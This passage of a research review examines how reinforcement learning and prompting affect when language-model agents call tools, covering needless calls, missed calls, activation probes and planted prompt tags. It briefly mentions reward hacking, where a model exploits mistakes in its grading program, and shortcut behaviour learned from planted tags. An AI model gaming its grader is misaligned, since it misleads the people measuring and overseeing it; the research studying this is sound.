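In the worked example, the bonus has the most effect on the easy question, where calls are least useful. Suppose that all eight rollouts answer it correctly and four of them make one call each, so those four get a reward of 1.1 and the others get 1.0. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the rollouts with a call get +1 and the others get −1. A bonus of only 0.1 produces an average push towards calling of +1. This is about twice the push on the hard question, which the bonus raises only from +0.5 to about +0.54. Even a small bonus can therefore train a model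 to call tools on questions it can already answer, unless the developers remove those questions from the training set.

Even with the bonus, only some of Yu and colleagues' models settled into a "reactive" mode, with little reasoning and frequent calls. The others settled into a "deliberative" mode, with longer reasoning and fewer calls. The strongest models were deliberative, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded, a much higher share than in the reactive models. This is a correlation between finished runs, so it doesn't establish that calling less made the models better. Better models may need fewer attempts because their code works the first time. The better training recipes also penalized output that approached the length limit, which may have discouraged rollouts with many calls.

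Yu and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3 that its developers had trained to reason at great length before answering. It hardly used the code interpreter at first, and its calls fell to zero during reinforcement learning despite the bonus. A bonus can reinforce only calls that occur, so a model that almost never makes one gets very little signal. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, it called the interpreter actively during training. The call rate after training therefore depended heavily on how the model used tools beforehand.

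In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) compared training with and without a bonus for tool use. They started with Mini-o3, an agent that answers questions about images and can zoom in on part of a picture, and trained it further on questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher. With the bonus, a correct answer earned more if the agent had zoomed at least once. The share of rollouts with a zoom rose from about 20% to 100%, and accuracy on the test benchmark reached 59.9%, compared with 59.2% without the bonus.

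The extra zooms mostly covered the same parts of the image. Halfway through training, the agent with the bonus made roughly three times as many crops per question as the control, but its crops overlapped just as much. The bonus may also have hurt performance outside the training task. On a separate depth-perception benchmark, the agent scored 77.6% before this training, 76.7% after training without the bonus and 74.5% after training with it. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on medical images with a different agent and a wider set of tools, and the bonus again made tool use nearly universal while raising accuracy by less than one point.

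### Runs in which calls fell

In the run that rewarded only correct answers, without the bonus, the share of rollouts with a zoom fell from about 20% to 2% while accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues call this tool-use collapse. It also happened with a training set five times as large and with the medical agent. An outcome-only reward therefore doesn't always increase calls, even in an agent that already knows how to use its tool.

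Kim and colleagues suggest that rollouts with a zoom are longer and harder to complete, so training favours direct answers. They had already tried to avoid this by excluding rollouts that ran over the limit from the comparison instead of counting them as failures. By the arithmetic of the worked example, a steady fall in zoom use suggests that rollouts with a zoom were wrong more often than those without. This could easily happen if most questions depend on the whole scene, because a close-up then adds length and leaves out the surroundings.

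They also trained a copy that could never zoom. It reached 58.1%, about a point below the agent that could zoom but almost stopped doing so. When they added a training term that encouraged varied output, the agent with the tool reached 62.9% and the one without it reached 57.8%, although the agent with the tool was zooming in just 3% of rollouts by the end. They infer that early tool use helps the model learn and then becomes unnecessary. If they are right, some calls that look like waste during training are useful practice. Wang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a model gets no practice at a task it delegates.

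Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found less sign of scaffolding. They also trained image models to zoom, using GRPO and an outcome-only reward, and trained matching copies without the tool. Tested without the tool, the copies scored about the same as the models trained with it (64.4% against 63.6% for one model, 67.8% against 68.1% for the other). The researchers didn't add the term for varied output, with which Kim and colleagues saw the largest benefit.

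Their main experiment separates useful calls from harmful ones. At 21 points during training, they tested each model on six benchmarks, once with the tool and once without. They counted a gain when the model was wrong without the tool and right after a call, and a harm when it was right without the tool and wrong after a call. Harm from calls fell steadily in Qwen3-VL, which already had experience with zooming. In Qwen2.5-VL, which had none, much of the early harm came from questions where the model didn't make a call. Describing the tool in the prompt was enough to cause errors, and training reduced these errors.

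Gains from the tool, however, levelled off early in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL, partly because the models got fewer questions wrong on their own. By Ma and colleagues' measure, 70% to 78% of the change in accuracy during training also occurred without the tool. Training mainly made the tool less disruptive. The researchers also tried a bonus for tool calls, but it mostly changed how often the models called the tool and produced no lasting improvement on hard questions.

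After training, Qwen2.5-VL still skipped tool calls it needed. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that the model got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. It made no call on 271 of them. They inspected 100 of those by hand and judged that the model should have used the zoom tool on 82. When it did zoom, it picked the wrong part of the image about half the time. A simple explanation for the missing calls is that when GRPO rewards only the final answer and all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is 0, just as when all eight succeed, so training on that question doesn't make the needed call more likely.

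The strongest evidence against a general rise in calls comes from *KARL* (2026), in which researchers at Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer difficult questions by searching collections of documents. In the task with the longest searches, the agent had up to 200 steps to identify a person or thing that met several conditions. The reward depended on the answer and included no penalty for searching.

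The training method differs from GRPO but treats groups with equal rewards similarly. It gives each rollout a target for how much more or less likely it should become, proportional to its reward minus a baseline computed from the group. When all the rewards are equal, the baseline equals the reward, so the target is no change. Before training, the Databricks team also removed questions that the agent always or never solved.

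Questions that the original model solved in all sixteen attempts contributed nothing to training, yet the average rollout on them shortened from 51.1 steps to 36.3, the largest fall of any group. This change must have come from what the agent learned on other questions. It is the clearest evidence that a tendency to gather more or less information can spread from some questions to others, though in this case the agent gathered less.

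The team also looked at 87 test questions for which the original model and two successive trained versions all found every document they needed. Most of the searches came after the agent had all the evidence. The average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 and then to 32, while the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%. The biggest drop was in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, where searches after the last needed document fell from 134 to 56.5. The remaining searches also became more varied, with the final version finding 37% more distinct documents than the original model over the same number of queries.

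Some redundant checking remained. In one rollout, the agent found the right answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches before giving it. Some of these searches confirmed that the answer met all the conditions in the question, and others seem only to have increased the agent's confidence.

This result probably differs from Zeng and colleagues' rising curves largely because the models started at different call counts. Zeng and colleagues' 7B model started at about two calls per problem and was allowed up to sixteen, and longer attempts could solve problems that short ones couldn't. GLM 4.5 Air was already making dozens of searches on questions it could reliably answer, and its longest rollouts mostly failed, some of them by using all 200 steps without answering. In both cases, training moves the agent towards the rollouts that succeed. Near the step limit, an outcome-only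 reward acts like a penalty on calls, because an agent that runs out of steps before answering gets no reward.

Training can also make an agent stop searching too soon. The trained agent gave up early more often than the original model. On a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics, it stopped after 13 searches without giving an answer, although the figures it needed were already in its results. The Databricks team suggests that the agent may have learned a spurious link between short searches and correct answers. That would lead it to stop searching whether or not it had the information it needed.

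## Calling tools for questions the model can already answer

An agent that called tools out of habit, whatever the question, would call them as often on questions it can answer alone as on questions it can't. Average call counts can't show this because they combine both kinds of question. Several research groups have therefore sorted questions by whether a given model needs tools to answer them, then checked how often it calls tools on each kind. Most of these groups tested released chat models, so their results rarely show how reinforcement learning contributed to the behavior.

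### Easy and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues gave sixteen models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, with and without a Python interpreter. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. The table gives the average for each group of models.

| Models | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on easy problems, without and with the tool |
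|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial or frontier models | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2%, 86.4% |
| Four models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2%, 89.9% |
| Six open general models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8%, 81.3% |

The models make only 0.05 to 0.15 more tool calls per hard problem than per easy one. On easy problems, having the tool lowers their accuracy by 3.3 to 14.5 points.

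Individual models differ widely. Qwen3-8B averages 0.56 calls on easy problems and 0.92 on hard ones, so its calls follow difficulty to some extent. SimpleTIR-7B, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, averages 1.20 and 1.83, and it is seven points more accurate on easy problems with the tool than without it. The large loss among open models comes mostly from two Llama models, which lose 28 and 49 points. The four Qwen models in that group lose 2.5 points on average.

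ReTool-32B looks most like a model that calls tools out of habit, regardless of the problem. It makes slightly fewer calls on hard problems than on easy ones (2.90 against 3.09). But Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was trained from, was already nearly as insensitive to difficulty (1.58 against 1.47), so the training increased the number of calls but did not cause the insensitivity. ReTool-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also make about as many calls on easy problems as on hard ones. Each of these models has only 45 to 124 hard problems, so a modest difference could easily go undetected.

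The sorting is also flawed, because Zeng and colleagues appear to have used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. A problem that a model solves 55% of the time will land in the hard group about a quarter of the time, with a recorded score of at most 37.5%. New attempts with the tool would average 55% even if the tool did nothing. This exaggerates the benefit of tools on hard problems and, to a smaller degree, their harm on easy ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's reported accuracy without tools, only about 36% on these grade-school problems, is also hard to believe and probably reflects trouble extracting its answers.

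Sorting questions into narrower bins avoids the loose cut-off at one half. Zeng and colleagues ran models 1,024 times without tools on each GSM8K and AIME question, grouped the questions into eleven bins by the share of correct answers, and then ran eight attempts with the tool. Qwen3-8B still averages 2.2 calls on questions it gets right more than 90% of the time without tools. No tool can raise its chance of success on these questions by more than 0.1, so the calls are not worth making at a penalty of 0.05 each, which totals 0.11.

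The number of calls stayed roughly level across the bins. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on questions that they almost never solved alone. That isn't always a mistake, since a model that can't set up a competition problem has nothing useful to compute. The figure of 2.2 is much higher than the 0.56 calls that Qwen3-8B made on easy GSM8K problems in the first comparison, although such problems make up most of the top bin. The prompts or settings probably differed, and if so, those differences affect the call rate much more than difficulty does.

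### Why an unneeded tool lowers accuracy

Zeng and colleagues blame the lower accuracy on the clutter that calls add to the context. Some of their own figures don't fit this. On AIME problems that GLM-4.6 finds easy, it averages 0.07 calls per attempt, so at most 7% of its attempts contain a call. Its accuracy nevertheless falls by 15.8 points. Even if every call had ruined a correct answer, calls would explain less than half of the fall. (This group has only fifteen problems, and the sorting flaw inflates the loss.)

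Giving a model a tool can make it fail questions it could otherwise answer, even if it doesn't call the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) paired 500 questions that models can answer from memory with tools from the same subject that can't supply the answer. For example, one question asks for the currency code of the euro, and the tool converts currencies. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. On a question whose answer is "anemometer", it was correct without a weather tool, but with one it replied that it could only provide weather information.

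The models seem to have treated the tool as a limit on what they were allowed to answer. When Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction that tools are optional and don't restrict the model's general knowledge, Flash-Lite recovered to 64.4% and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 38.0% to 83.6%. Two of the six models had lost little accuracy without the instruction. A Python interpreter is a much less specific tool than a weather lookup, so the effect on GSM8K may be smaller. Still, a loss of accuracy when a tool is available is not by itself evidence of harmful calls.

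Tool calls can also make answers worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote descriptions of 500 people, places and things. Working from memory, it described 150 of them with almost no factual errors. When it had to search first, 48 of those 150 descriptions got worse, though their scores were already near the top and had little room to rise. Among the other 350, 44% improved. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the researchers swapped tool results for plausible but false ones. Fourteen models adopted the false web search results 68.0% of the time on average, and false results often replaced correct answers that the models gave without tools.

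### Tools that cannot help

When every available tool is irrelevant to the request, a model can tell that it shouldn't call one without knowing its own limits. Zeng and colleagues tested models on such cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use. On average, the leading models correctly refrained from calling a tool 80.2% of the time, and the open models 62.5%.

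Clear instructions may prevent most such calls. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave nineteen models tools and a prompt explaining when to call them and when not to. On 250 questions from fields such as finance and medicine that the models should have answered directly, seventeen of them each called a tool at most 1.61% of the time. On 750 other questions that required a tool, the same seventeen skipped the call 12% to 29% of the time, so their main fault was calling tools too rarely.

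The other two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, called a tool on 77.7% and 98.4% of the questions that needed none. Size doesn't explain the difference between models, because Qwen2.5-72B made no needless calls. The cause is unknown, since Soni did not compare versions of any model from before and after reinforcement learning.

### Needed calls and actual calls

Cheng and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator, and on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search tool. For each model, they first used ten runs without tools to label each question as needing a tool or not. They then ran the model once on each question with the tool available, always taking its most probable next token, and recorded whether it called the tool.

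This sorts questions into four cells by whether a tool call was needed and whether the model made one. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the model made a needless call or missed a needed one. On arithmetic, the rate was lowest for Qwen3-4B (26.5%) and highest for Llama-3.2-3B (54.0%). On TruthfulQA, it ranged from 30.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 41.8% for Qwen3-4B. The table gives needless and missing calls as shares of all questions, and its last two columns are calculated from the counts in the four cells.

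| Model and test | Needless calls | Missing calls | Call rate when needed | Call rate when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 38.2% | 3.5% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 13.2% | 17.9% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 12.0% | 14.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 23.1% | 18.7% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 8.4% | 30.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 14.9% | 15.9% | 43% | 21% |
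| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 15.0% | 39.0% | 25% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 12.7% | 20.1% | 26% | 17% |

Qwen3-8B makes too many tool calls on arithmetic and too few on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-4B does the opposite, though less strongly. On arithmetic, both Llama models skip far more necessary calls than they make unnecessary ones.

The labels probably overstate how many needed calls the model failed to make. A tool is marked as needed if the model fails even once in ten runs with some randomness, and the model might well have answered the same question correctly by always taking its most probable token. The count of needless calls is more reliable, because the model answered those questions correctly in all ten runs.

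A habit of calling tools regardless of context fits these results poorly, because in seven of the eight rows the call rate is 6 to 31 percentage points higher when the model needs the tool. A general tendency to call tools also can't explain why a model's main error changes with the subject.

Call rates also vary widely between studies. Llama-3.1-8B used the calculator on 19% of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems but called a tool on nearly all of Soni's no-tool questions. Llama-3.2-3B called a tool on 28% of the same arithmetic problems, but in *To Call or Not to Call* it used a calculator on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers. Those word problems are harder, so some of the rise is reasonable. When asked to describe people, places and things, however, Llama-3.2-3B searched every time and a Mistral model never did, although a search would have helped both on about half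 of the items. These differences suggest that the prompt, the tool and the format of calls matter at least as much as any fixed tendency in the model.

Agents that have gone through long training with tools could still have a habit of calling them unnecessarily. Cheng and colleagues did not compare any model before and after such training. That comparison would require filling in the four cells twice for the same model and labelling again which questions need a tool, because training also changes what the model can answer without tools.

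### Two directions in the activations

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the point where the decisions go wrong. At each layer, a model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

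They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They did this at every layer for each of the last twenty tokens of the question, and tested the probes on the 30% of questions they had held out. The probe for calls worked well at almost every layer and token. The probe for need worked well on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA it worked well at fewer of them.

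Cheng and colleagues compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the model based its calls on need, one might expect a cosine near 1. In the Qwen models, the directions partly agreed in the middle layers on arithmetic. They were nearly perpendicular at the last token in the late layers, where the model chooses its next token. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine at that point was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

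Cheng and colleagues use the term "knowing-doing gap" for this together with the finding that the need probe was usually right when the model's action was wrong. Uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the need probe was close to certain on many of the questions where the model acted wrongly.

The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because two probes can have perpendicular directions and still always agree. This could happen if two of the numbers in the activations always rose and fell together, and each probe put all its weight on a different one. Need and action also show some link in the call rates, since Qwen3-8B calls the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needs the tool and 45% of the others.

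Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Cheng and colleagues pushed the activations of two models along the call direction and reversed between 94.5% and 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic, so that direction influences calls. They did not push along the need direction, because no output reveals what the model believes. The experiment would still be worth running, because if pushing towards "needed" left the call rate unchanged, the decision to call would not depend on that direction.

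### Letting the probe decide

Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to control tool calls. If the probe predicted that the model needed a tool, the software forced the token that starts a call, and otherwise it blocked that token. On held-out arithmetic problems, the mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The reductions on TruthfulQA were smaller, from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama.

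Qwen3-8B could have made much of its gain on arithmetic without learning when it needs the calculator. It needs the calculator on only 14.5% of the problems, so taking it away would have cut the mismatch rate to about 14.5%. The Llama result is more impressive, because Llama-3.1-8B needs the calculator on 40.6% of the problems, and neither banning calls nor forcing them would have helped. The mismatch rate also weights a needless call and a missing one equally, although a missing call is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

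### What a probe can show about belief

A probe learns from labels that record whether the model failed. It can combine clues in the activations that the model itself never combines, and so detect a failure that the model does not.

Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether it needed a tool, yes or no, and then had it solve the problem. The answers poorly matched whether the model actually needed a tool, with correlations on arithmetic between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 is no better than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B answered no to every TruthfulQA question. But the models mostly acted on their answers. On arithmetic, three of the four contradicted their answer in at most 5.4% of cases.

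If the probe's output counts as the model's judgement, the model judges well but doesn't act on that judgement. The misjudged-knowledge explanation fits if the stated answer counts instead, because the model is then acting on a poor judgement. Cheng and colleagues prefer the probe, partly because asking the question changed up to 49% of the models' decisions to call, so the stated answers may not reflect ordinary use. This is a fair reason to distrust the stated answers, but it doesn't show that the probe's output is a belief.

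*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports stronger probe results on a wider range of tasks. The researchers built fifteen kinds of task, such as arithmetic, factual lookup and predicting the output of code, each at three levels of difficulty. They ran six models without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Their probe, which read the activations at the end of the prompt, reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

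The tasks may make this easier than it sounds, because many of the hard ones involve invented names, made-up ciphers or numbers in the trillions, which a probe could recognise without any information about what the model can do. When the researchers applied one model's probe to ordinary search questions without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. They also trained a probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, that probe led to 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the probe trained on the model's own failures, so knowing the particular model's limits helped only slightly. The researchers say they have not shown that the probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

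Their difficulty levels also make some sensible calls look wasteful. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 "easy" tasks, but it solves only about 37% of those tasks without tools. Llama-3.3-70B is a better example of overuse, since it solves about 75% of them without tools but made 1,482 calls.

Other probes have given more modest results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports probes that correctly predicted whether a step required a tool about 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Google's Gemma, with errors in both directions. In *To Call or Not to Call*, classifiers trained on activations predicted whether a tool was needed better than most models' own answers did, but did not reliably predict whether the tool would help. The call condition requires both that the tool is needed and that it would help, so a model that can't answer a question should still not search if the search will find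 nothing.

### Telling a model that calls are expensive

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the six models made an average of 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard task when the prompt described tool use as expensive and asked for it sparingly. They cut back without further training, which is evidence against a rigid habit of calling tools, and they cut back more where calls were less useful.

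They also skipped calls they needed, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. In a separate test, the researchers used the probe to begin each response with a sentence saying whether the model could solve the task directly or needed a tool. This removed about as many calls overall (0.48 per task, compared with 0.46), but accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 8.4. That average includes a 9.8-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B.

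The prompt test doesn't cleanly measure how models weigh the benefits and drawbacks of tool calls, because "use sparingly" also tells them to make fewer calls. A model could obey by calling less on every task, without weighing whether each call is worthwhile. The lost accuracy on hard tasks suggests that the models did some of this.

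## Calls triggered by surface features of the prompt

Models also call tools more or less often after changes to the prompt that have no bearing on whether a call would help. The source of this sensitivity is hard to trace in a released model. Yang and colleagues created it deliberately by planting a tag in an agent's training data. Their test for cue-bound calls compares the same question with and without a cue.

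### Training with a planted tag

They trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions. Half came from Natural Questions, which contains factual queries people had typed into a search engine, and half from DeepMath, which contains difficult mathematics problems. The agent could search or run Python code. GPT-5 Nano checked each final answer against the reference, and the reward depended only on that check. Training lasted only 30 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per question, or about two passes through the data.

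In the main training runs, the tag appeared only on factual questions. One version was a web-index label and another was an answer-format tag, and neither contained information that helped with the question. After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the tag. Without it, the agent searched on 0% to 3% of the problems. The web-index tag raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 19.9 points on DeepMath. The answer-format tag raised it by 9.5 and 21.7 points, respectively. The agent had not trained on GSM8K, so the association carried over to an unfamiliar problem set.

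How GRPO assigns credit suggests how this happened. Searching evidently helped on the factual questions, because a copy of the model trained without tags went from about 25% to about 55% accuracy on them. Each update made searching more likely on prompts like those where it had succeeded, and all of those prompts contained both a factual question and the tag. Because the tag never appeared with a mathematics problem, an agent that learned to search when it saw the tag would have earned the same reward as one that learned to search when the question was factual.

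Yang and colleagues compared the trained agents with the model before training and with copies trained on the same questions without tags. This comparison is much better evidence that reinforcement learning can cause needless calls than anything measured on finished models. The habit that training produced depends on the tags. The agent hardly ever searched on untagged mathematics problems, even though training had taught it to search on factual questions and did not penalize calls.

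The tag may still work by raising the agent's estimate of how useful a search will be, for example because the prompt mentions a web index. The extra calls would then come from misjudging the tool. A test with a broken search engine would help separate the two explanations.

The answer-format tag also lowered the agent's accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop of 11.8 points is larger than the share of tagged problems on which the agent searched (9.5%), so the tag probably caused some wrong answers on problems where the agent didn't search.

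### Which tags trigger calls

Most of the tags that Yang and colleagues planted had no effect. They repeated the experiment with code-like tags, such as a code label and a directory path, and also swapped the pairings, so that code-like tags accompanied factual questions and search-like tags accompanied mathematics. The last column below gives the change, in percentage points, in needless calls when the tag is present.

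| Tag in training | Questions that carried it | Test questions | Change in needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | Factual | Mathematics | Searches: +39.2 on GSM8K, +19.9 on DeepMath |
| Answer format | Factual | Mathematics | Searches: +9.5 on GSM8K, +21.7 on DeepMath |
| Code-like (three tags) | Factual | Mathematics | Searches: 0.0 to +0.5 on GSM8K, +0.1 to +3.5 on DeepMath |
| Code-like | Mathematics | Factual | Python runs: almost none |
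| Search-like (three tags) | Mathematics | Factual | Python runs: −1.2 to +2.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a tag triggers calls only when the agent has learned to use the tool reliably and the tag's meaning fits the tool.

The evidence for the second condition is fairly clean because, in the first three rows, the agent practises searching on the same kind of question and only the tag differs. Search-like tags had large effects, while code-like tags had effects about as small as those of adding a tag to prompts for agents that never trained with one.

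The case for competence is weaker, because no pair of runs differs only in competence. In the copy trained on mathematics without tags, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 58.2% before training to 56.4% after. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent had no reliable use of Python that a tag could become associated with. But mathematics and factual questions also differ in whether using the tool improves accuracy. If rollouts that ran code succeeded no more often than rollouts that did not, GRPO would not have made code more likely, with or without a tag. Training for longer, until Python does raise accuracy, and then testing the code-like tags again would show which matters. The last row of the table can't separate the two explanations, since neither condition holds there.

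Something like the competence condition does appear in research on reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a mistake in the program that grades it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such mistakes, concludes that a model too weak to produce output that fools the grader can't learn to exploit the mistake.

### Tags without a fitting meaning

An experiment on a different task suggests that a model can learn a shortcut from text whose meaning is unrelated to the task, though related meaning strengthens the shortcut. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a related Qwen model that accepts images to rate picture quality from 1 to 5. They added text to the prompt that matched the true rating on about 90% of the training images. They measured the effect by showing the model the same image with the text for a good picture and with the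 text for a bad one.

A statement that the image came from a good or a bad source moved the rating by 1.36 points. An arbitrary letter, A or B, moved it by 0.11 points. Showing a neutral sentence eight times instead of once moved it by 0.59 points, although the sentence contained no information about quality and the repetition had almost no effect on the model before training.

Li and colleagues also ran a control that Yang and colleagues' main runs lack. They trained matching models on the same text, shuffled so that it no longer predicted the rating. The text moved these models' ratings by less than 0.01 points. One kind of text, a stated preliminary rating, had shifted the untrained model's own rating by 0.82. Training with shuffled text nearly eliminated that effect, and training with predictive text raised it to 1.37. So reinforcement learning can create or remove a dependence on surface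 features, depending on whether they predict reward.

The arbitrary sentence worked there because picture quality is hard to judge, so a model that relies on the added text earns more reward than one that only looks at the image. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the code-like tags failed to trigger searches because they offered no such advantage, since the question itself shows whether it is factual. When two features predict reward equally well, the model's earlier tendencies probably decide which one it follows.

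Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a much simpler agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though the training reward gave it no reason to prefer colour over shape. A model that has read a great deal of text about web indexes and searching may be similarly inclined to connect the two.

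### How many counterexamples it takes

Yang and colleagues then put the answer-format tag on some mathematics questions as well, so that it no longer always accompanied a factual one.

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
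| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is still clear at 80% but gone at 70%. Counterexamples work because the agent can fail on them. A search on a tagged mathematics question usually returns nothing useful, and if that rollout does worse than the rest of its group, the update makes the agent less likely to search when the tag is present.

Langosco and colleagues needed far fewer counterexamples in a video game called CoinRun. Their agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there, and it kept doing so after they moved the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent in Yang and colleagues' runs started with a language model's associations and trained for 30 steps, so it may have seen too few counterexamples to unlearn the link. A little variety is not always enough,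 though. When Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position within a region near one corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for that corner unless the region was quite large.

The exact position of the threshold is uncertain because each row of the table comes from a single training run with one random seed. The drop from 11.7 to nothing between neighbouring rows could partly reflect which runs happened to pick up the association early. All of the runs also used the same Qwen model, and the quick response to 30 steps of training may be partly a trait of that family. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on random rewards raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards.

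A perfect correlation between a surface feature and a tool is plausible because developers often assemble training data from several collections, each with its own template. If every question that needs a search uses one format and every mathematics problem uses another, the format identifies the tool as reliably as an explicit tag would.

### A judge that marks needless calls

To break the association, Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that GPT-5 Nano judged unnecessary after reading the question and the call. With this penalty, needless searches fell to nearly zero for all the tags, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of the agents trained without tags.

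Unlike an outcome-only reward, the penalty also trains the agent on questions it always gets right. If one of eight correct rollouts ran a needless search, the 0.5 deduction gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65.

It is less obvious why this removes searches triggered by the tag, since in the main runs the agent never saw a tagged mathematics question during training. The judge presumably marked some searches on tagged factual questions as unnecessary too. The tag would then no longer reliably indicate that searching would be rewarded, and the agent would have to use the question itself to decide whether to search.

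The judge's standard is stricter than a user might want. Its instructions count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and they list double-checking as unnecessary. But the agent in training is a small model that fails about two in five DeepMath problems. It may need Python for a calculation that a stronger model could do without it, and the penalty would still discourage the call. Accuracy on mathematics is also a weak check on whether the agent kept its useful searches, because an agent that had stopped searching altogether would pass it.

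### Wording in released models

Surface features also change tool-call rates in models trained without planted tags, though none of the following studies compares a model before and after reinforcement learning.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found coding requests in which changing one verb decides whether Qwen3-8B makes a call. The model calls the coding tool when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept only the pairs in which the switch occurred, so the effect is not universal, and the verb is a reasonable clue to what the user wants. The effect of the rest of the prompt is more surprising. With the full set of instructions, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for a request to analyse code. When the prompt contained only the template showing how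 to format a call, both probabilities were above 0.99. Without the template, both were practically zero.

Gong and colleagues conclude that the template makes tool calls the default response to anything that looks like a task, and that words such as "discuss" suppress these calls. When they switched off the five internal features that contributed most to the suppression, the model made calls on 25.5% of the analysis requests. They found the same pattern in six other models from three families. This default resembles a habit triggered by the call template, but the developers trained these models in several ways, any of which could have produced it.

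Wording can also make a model skip calls it needs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked six open models the same questions in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. On questions about molecules, models that called a tool were right at least 97% of the time, but the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B made a call varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the variation came from a clause asking for the answer alone. Its call rate on questions about graphs (networks of nodes and links) varied by 69 points between wordings, but by only 9 after the researchers deleted the clause.

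Those models wrote their calls as plain lines of text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski switched three of the models to the calling format their developers had built in, all three called a tool on every molecule question, whatever the wording. On mathematics problems, where the calculator and equation solver mattered less, Qwen3-8B's call rate in the built-in format still ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the wording. In the plain-text version of that test, its accuracy was 82% with or without the tools, so many of the calls at the higher rates were probably unnecessary.

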